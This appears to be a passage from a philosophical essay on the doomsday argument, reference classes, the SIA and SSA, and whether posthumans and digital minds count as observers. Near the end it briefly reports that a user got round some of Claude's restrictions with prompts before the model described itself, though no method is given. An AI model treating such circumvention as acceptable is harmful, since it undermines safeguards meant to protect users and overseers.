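Bostrom's switch to observer-moments weakens the doomsday argument. The argument now works only if beings in the distant future would have many observer-moments in the same reference class as a person's present one. Bostrom points out that these beings may have different beliefs, think about different questions, and have technologically enhanced brains. He concludes that the argument can persuade only people who already accept a very inclusive reference class, and that nobody is obliged to accept one. He does think it gives stronger grounds for doubting that enormous numbers of people very like us will live in the future than for doubting that humanity will survive in some form.

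Neal rejects the comparison with priors because a prior expresses a belief about the world, and the choice of which beings to count does not. He thinks that choice reflects an ethical judgement, if anything. Two people who agreed on every physical fact could then disagree about whether humanity will colonise the galaxy because they disagreed about whom to count.

### Is the class chosen to suit the answer?

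Bostrom says he narrows the class partly because the universal class has implausible consequences. Philosophers often revise a principle because it gives bad results in particular cases, but the revised principle should then give good results in similar cases. That is hard to achieve in both of the thought experiments "Incubator" and "Blackbeards and Whitebeards", because the white-bearded observers must be outside the class in the first and inside it in the second.

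To explain the difference, Bostrom tentatively suggests that a reference class should contain only those who are applying the same rule to the same uncertainty. In Incubator, an observer with a white beard already knows how the coin landed, whereas in Blackbeards and Whitebeards everybody is still uncertain.

A version of Incubator in which the machine creates two black-bearded observers after tails, instead of one, reveals a problem with this suggestion. There are now two observers either way. Both have black beards after tails, but only one does after heads, so a black beard should lower the probability of heads to 1/3, just as it favours the first theory in Blackbeards and Whitebeards. But a white beard still proves heads, and if that is a reason to leave the white-bearded observer out of the reference class, the probability stays at 1/2. To get 1/3 here and still avoid the shift in the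 original case, Bostrom would have to include the white-bearded observer in this version and exclude him from the original, although that observer knows exactly as much in both.

Neal makes a more general argument against narrow classes, based on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she has to give the probability of heads. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom finds that the answer depends on her reference class. It is 1/2 if the class contains only her awakenings in the experiment, and close to 1/3 if it also contains many experiences of other people.

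Neal gives Beauty a companion, the Prince, whom the experimenters wake on both days however the coin lands. When the Prince wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he puts the probability of heads at 1/3, because he was certain to see this after tails but had only an even chance of seeing it after heads. Beauty has the same information, but if her reference class contains only her own awakenings, she will say 1/2, and they will still disagree after discussing it. If each of them counts the awakenings of both, they agree on 2/5, but that answer would change again if more companions joined them. Neal concludes that people who share all their information must share a reference class. This rules out many narrow classes, but it also means that a person has to know everyone she ought to agree with before she can choose a class.

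The 2012 forum post draws the opposite lesson from Bostrom's difficulties and keeps the universal class. It combines this class with a simple model in which a population grows exponentially, peaks briefly and collapses. In this model, most experience occurs near the peak. People seem to be near the peak now, since more than 20% of all human experience up to 2012 had occurred since 1900. If civilisations usually spread into space or kept a high population for thousands of years, present-day experience would be very untypical. The post therefore treats the match between the class, the model and the observed population as support for both the class and the model.

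The match supports the universal class less than it seems to. Suppose that humanity will spread through the galaxy, and that a person's class contains only observer-moments from before anyone knows this. Her experience of living on a crowded planet is then typical of her class too. The narrow class with an optimistic model therefore fits the observations about as well as the universal class with a pessimistic one. The universal class is simpler, as the post says, but it also supports advice like the serpent's, and that has to be weighed against its simplicity.

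### Doing without the choice

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) cancels the doomsday shift and, in most cases, makes it unnecessary to choose a reference class. A person who accepts it multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers the hypothesis implies. In the earlier example, the prior was 5% for a total of 200 billion humans and 95% for 200 trillion. Applying the SIA multiplies the odds on the larger total by 1,000, which reduces the probability of the smaller total to about 0.005%. Taking the person's birth rank into account then multiplies the odds on the smaller total by 1,000, which returns its probability to 5%.

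Neal shows that the size of the reference class cancels out when the SIA and SSA are combined. Suppose that on some hypothesis the class has C members, of whom D have exactly the person's evidence. The SIA multiplies the prior by C and the SSA multiplies it by D/C, so together they multiply it by D. Two people who use different reference classes therefore get the same result, as long as each class includes everybody who could have had that evidence.

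Bostrom rejects the SIA because of a case he calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Neal's version, one cosmological theory implies about ten intelligent species and another implies about ten trillion, and ordinary evidence supports them equally. A philosopher who accepts the SIA will consider the second theory a trillion times more probable before anyone has tested it. If experiments then seem to refute that theory, the philosopher will think it more likely that the experimenters made a mistake or committed fraud than that the theory is false. Bostrom adds that if a person gives any prior probability above zero to an infinite number of observers, the SIA raises it to 100%.

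Neal's own method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, has no reference class. A person considers everything she remembers and works out how probable it is, on each hypothesis, that somebody with exactly those memories exists. Suppose she has volunteered for an experiment and knows only that it has between 1 and 20 subjects, with every number equally likely. Her memories are so detailed that any given subject is very unlikely to share them, so the chance that some subject does is proportional to the number of subjects. Twenty subjects are therefore 20 times as probable as one. This seems right, because she was more likely to be recruited if the experimenters needed more people.

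The method produces no doomsday shift when applied to the future of humanity. A person's memories include a great deal about the present century, and people born in the distant future would have almost no chance of sharing them. The number of such future people therefore makes almost no difference to the probability that somebody has these memories.

The method usually gives the same results as the SSA and the SIA combined, so it also favours the cosmological theory with more species. Neal defends this result when the two theories give the universe the same size and differ only in how densely observers fill it. If the sizes differ, he thinks the case is too far from ordinary experience to show anything. In a sufficiently vast universe, however, somebody is almost certain to have any given set of memories, so the memories no longer favour one theory over another. Bostrom found the same fault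 in the minimal class. Neal at first sets such universes aside and deals with infinite ones separately, but vast universes are the ones for which Bostrom thought a reference class was indispensable.

In *The Noonday Argument*, the astronomer Brian Lacki (2021) objects to both the SSA and the SIA. Lacki argues that the SSA with a universal class counts against every theory on which there are many observers unlike oneself, and ultimately favours the theory that one is alone in the world. The factors by which it disfavours these theories can exceed 10^40. Someone who trusted such factors would have to treat the discovery of a galaxy-spanning civilisation as a hoax if there were even a one-in-a-billion chance that scientists had faked their data. Lacki finds the SIA no more realistic, since nobody begins by assuming that a galactic future is 10^20 times as probable as extinction this century.

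Lacki replaces the fixed class with a set of weights. A person first describes in detail the physical outcomes that each theory allows, and works out what someone at each possible location should believe about them. She then weights these provisional judgements according to what she knows about her own location. The weights act as a reference class with probabilistic membership, and they change as she learns more about where she is. Facts about her own location do not count directly for or against a physical theory, so she cannot use her birth rank to predict an early end for humanity. Lacki allows that the doomsday argument can work for an outside observer, who could sample a member of a population without belonging to it.

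## Would posthumans and AI minds count?

The observers who would make people alive today look unusually early would mostly live in the far future, and many might not be human. Leslie allowed much-modified descendants to be either counted or left out, and in 1996 he thought this question could wait. He saw little chance that human thought would be transferred in the next few centuries to machines that people would call human. Bostrom replies in *The Doomsday Argument* that many who had thought seriously about the subject expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Few people would call today's language models human, but these models can already discuss the doomsday argument, so whether a machine can be an observer is no longer a remote question.

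### Posthumans and the 1998 exchange

Bostrom points out that humans might evolve or re-engineer themselves into posthumans who belong to a different reference class. In that case the doomsday argument would show only that the transition will probably happen before the total number of humans who have ever lived becomes vastly larger than it is now. In Neal's example, our descendants colonise the galaxy only after they start implanting computers in their brains. If the implants disqualify them from the class, the argument may not make colonisation any less probable.

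In August 1998 Bostrom and Hanson discussed these successors on a mailing list. Another member had suggested that most future minds might be uploads (human minds transferred to computers), and that people alive now might still be about halfway through the organic human race. Bostrom replied, "But what's so relevant about being organic?"

Hanson then imagined that every intelligence is either biological, living for decades at most, or postbiological, living for thousands to billions of years. He thought a biological person should consider himself typical of biological minds. If the number of biological minds kept growing exponentially, the person should expect them to last only a few more decades. But he could infer little from this about how many postbiological minds would follow. Hanson's reason was that the person could become postbiological only by converting during his own lifetime, which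 would make him one of the first.

Bostrom answered that if biological and postbiological minds belong to one class, as tall and short people do, then being biological is evidence that postbiological minds do not vastly outnumber biological ones. He thought it unclear whether they do, and suspected a loophole if postbiological minds are fundamentally different. Hanson objected to putting them in one class. Bostrom said that, as far as he knew, Leslie had never considered excluding postbiological minds for being too different. Leslie did allow some descendants to be left out, but based on what a person wants to know, not on how the descendants' minds work.

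A mind's material seems a poor basis for excluding it from the reference class. A footnote in *Observation Selection Theory* describes replacing a person's neurons one at a time with microprocessors that perform the same computations. Her behaviour would never change abruptly, and she would not notice any difference. If only organic minds counted, she would drop out of the class at some point during the procedure without knowing it. A successor that thinks about different things in a very different way is easier to exclude, at least if one accepts Bostrom's view that a reference class contains only relevantly similar observer-moments.

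### How the forecast changes

Suppose that 200 billion humans will live whatever happens. One hypothesis, with a prior of 5%, is that no digital minds follow them. The other, with a prior of 95%, is that 199.8 trillion do. If only humans count, any given birth rank has a probability of one in 200 billion on both hypotheses, so the probability that no digital minds follow stays at 5%. If digital minds count as well, the class has 200 trillion members on the second hypothesis. The calculation is then the same as in the original doomsday example, and the probability that none follow rises to about 98%.

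Extinction accounts for only part of this 98%. Humanity might die out before it builds digital minds, people might decide not to build them, or they might build trillions of machines that are not observers. The birth rank supports these possibilities equally, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the original 5% consisted of 1% for extinction, 1% for a decision not to build and 3% for machines that are not observers, the new figures would be about 20%, 20% and 59%.

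Counting only humans does not improve the outlook for humans. We can see this by adding a third hypothesis, in which 200 trillion humans live and no digital minds ever exist. The table below splits the 95% equally between the two large futures.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior if only humans count | Posterior if digital minds count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion humans, no digital minds | 5% | 9.5% | 98.1% |
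| 200 billion humans, then 199.8 trillion digital minds | 47.5% | 90.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 trillion humans, no digital minds | 47.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

If the reference class includes only humans, the probability that the human total stops at 200 billion rises from 52.5% to 99.9%, and most of that is the probability that AI replaces us. The replacement need not be violent, since people might upload themselves or gradually stop having children. Including digital minds in the class makes this replacement very improbable, so someone who would welcome digital successors gets a much better forecast from the humans-only class. A long human future is improbable with either class.

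### What would qualify an AI

Bostrom listed five candidate classes in 1996, and the one based on understanding the doomsday argument is the easiest to apply to a machine. Current language models can explain the argument, carry out the calculation and respond to objections, so by that standard they already belong to the class. Self-awareness is harder to establish, because a system might describe itself accurately without experiencing anything.

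In the same paper, Bostrom excluded things that do not think, such as oak trees, which nobody could have turned out to be, but he did not settle which thinking things count. Whether anyone could have turned out to be a language model seems to depend on whether the model has experiences.

Brewer and colleagues do not tie the reference class to consciousness. They say we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether language models, dogs or ants are conscious. That is true for questions about life, but anyone who asks how many conscious beings there will be has to form some view about whether machines can be conscious.

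*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about whether AI systems have, or will have, experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. The researchers' median probabilities were 1% that some AI system already had such experiences, 25% that one would by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 67 specialists in fields such as digital minds, AI and philosophy gave median probabilities of 20% that conscious computer systems would exist by 2030 and 65% by 2100. According to the report, its sample may include too many people who think digital minds are especially likely or important. Both surveys predate the current generation of models.

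An AI future might nevertheless contain very few observers. Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers whether AI would need subjective experience to match humans at various tasks, such as working as a judge or a therapist, and no majority said it would for any task. Alexander Lerchner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, goes further and argues that no computational system will ever be conscious, according to 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious*.

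Whether machines are conscious is a question of fact, and a person can give each answer a prior probability. But even knowing that they are conscious would not settle whether they belong in her reference class. Bostrom's relative class, for example, could exclude them.

### Copies and fast minds

Even if digital minds count, it is unclear how many there are. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and considers whether this makes one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that test, seventeen instances with the same aims and information might be one agent, and might become several if their aims later diverged.

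Language models raise the same difficulty without any deliberate copying. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a single model takes part in many conversations at once, on processors in different data centres. One mind might span all these conversations, or each might have its own. A mind might also last for only part of a conversation.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting computations instead of individuals. This avoids having to decide which processes belong to the same mind, but someone still has to work out how much computation amounts to a given quantity of thought or experience.

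Counting observer-moments helps account for differences in speed and lifespan. *Forecast for the Next Eon* recommends it partly because nobody can predict how long future observers will live or how fast they will process information. Bostrom measures observer-moments by subjective time, so a mind has more of them per second on a faster computer. A million minds running at 1,000 times human speed would have a billion human-years of experience every year, about an eighth as much as the world's eight billion people. A billion such minds would have a trillion human-years of experience every year and, by the rough estimate in the 2012 forum post, would match all human experience up to 2012 in one or two years.

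The million fast minds therefore count as a million if we count individuals and as a billion if we count human-years. If they are all copies of one mind, and copies do not count separately, they count as one. Counting subjective time does not settle whether copies count separately, because if two computers run the same mind through exactly the same experience, we still have to decide whether to count that experience once or twice.

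*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira 2017) proposes weighting observer-moments by the size of the mind that has them, so that one human moment counts for more than one mouse moment. Pereira compares this to the Earth's surface, which is mostly water even though there are more countries than oceans. Bostrom had also wondered whether clearer or more intense moments should count for more, and his Observation Equation can include such weights. But there is no agreed way to measure the size of a mind, and Pereira admits it is an open question whether human minds are large enough to outweigh those of the far more numerous animals.

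### Is being human evidence against conscious AI?

A forum post, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, argues that if conscious AIs will fill the future, almost every observer will be an AI. Since we are not AIs, it concludes that future AI systems are probably either not conscious or not numerous. The post puts little weight on this conclusion and leans towards the view that members of a civilisation cannot use such reasoning to predict its future.

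Pereira starts from a similar thought but reaches a different conclusion. Superintelligent machines would probably be numerous and have very large minds, so most conscious experience would be theirs. Human experience would then be atypical, and Pereira infers that we will probably not create such machines. This inference would fail if the philosopher John Searle is right. He used his Chinese Room argument to claim that a digital computer only manipulates symbols and therefore cannot be conscious. Pereira replies that individual neurons do not understand anything either, yet brains are conscious.

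Being human is evidence against a future with vast numbers of conscious AIs, but it cannot show which of these conclusions is right. The probability this future loses goes to the alternatives in proportion to their priors. Someone who is confident that advanced AI is coming but doubts that it will be conscious should mostly conclude, like the forum post, that it will not be conscious. Someone with the opposite priors should mostly agree with Pereira. A small number of conscious AIs would hardly matter, since a billion of them beside 100 billion humans would enlarge the reference class by only 1%.

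A comment under the post tests the argument with two possible universes. In each, 10^11 humans live and then create AI that kills them. In universe A the AI spreads as 10^50 conscious beings, and in universe B the AI is not conscious. If the universes are equally probable beforehand, a human who accepts the doomsday argument should assign a probability of about 10^-39 to being in universe A. A person who accepts the SIA first multiplies the odds on A by 10^39 and ends at 50%. The commenter finds the doomsday answer wildly overconfident because half of the humans who accept it would be wrong.

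But half of the humans who accept the doomsday answer would be wrong only if both universes exist. If both exist and everyone in them belongs to one class, half of all humans are in A, and the SSA also gives 50%. The two methods disagree only when just one universe exists, and then the humans who accept the doomsday answer are either all correct or all wrong. The comment therefore does not refute the inference.

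Bostrom's relative class offers a better reply. A conscious AI in universe A would know that AI can be conscious, just as the white-bearded observer in Incubator knows that the coin landed heads. If that knowledge is a reason to exclude the observer from the reference class, it is equally a reason to exclude the AI, and the human's probability stays at 50%. Defenders of the universal class would reject this reply, but they must also explain why being human isn't evidence that mice and other numerous animals lack consciousness. Pereira's weights are meant to solve that problem, but they are less convincing as support for the argument about AI because Pereira introduces them partly to make human experience typical.

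Brewer and colleagues use Full Indexical Conditioning to reach a milder conclusion, that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans are a large share of all conscious beings. If every share is equally likely beforehand, the probability that humans are the majority rises only from one half to three quarters, as it did for Wales. But the probability that humans are fewer than one in a thousand conscious beings falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The evidence is therefore weak for deciding between two fairly large shares, but strong against a very small share such as the one in universe A. Brewer and colleagues add that the hypothesis that best fits a person's evidence is that nobody else is conscious. Few people give that hypothesis a high enough prior to take it seriously.

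### How the argument looks to an AI

An AI that applies the argument to itself also has to choose a reference class. Suppose an early AI assigns a prior probability of 5% to one billion digital minds ever existing and 95% to one trillion. Its rank among digital minds is low enough to fit either total, and 200 billion humans will ever live in both cases. If its class contains only digital minds, it should put about 98% on the smaller total. If its class also includes humans, they act as outsiders. The class then has either 201 billion or 1.2 trillion members, and the probability of the smaller total is only about 24%.

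The AI also has to work out its rank. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) includes part of a conversation in which Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, said that each conversation brings a new "me" into existence. The user had first used prompts to get round some of Claude's restrictions, and a model's statements about itself are poor evidence of what it is. But if Claude was right, its rank is its place in the order of conversations, and the forecast is about how many more there will be. A small total might then mean only that conversations had become much longer. If instead the whole model is one observer, the forecast is about how many models people will build.

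Suppose the AI discusses the two totals with a woman whose reference class contains only humans. Her birth rank is equally probable on both totals, so she stays at 5% while the AI says 98%. If each counted the other, both would say 24%. Neal's principle that people who share all their information should share a reference class seems to require them to agree. But if the AI is conscious, it has evidence that she lacks, because it knows from its own experience that a digital mind can be an observer. It cannot pass this evidence on by telling her, since a machine with no experience could say the same.
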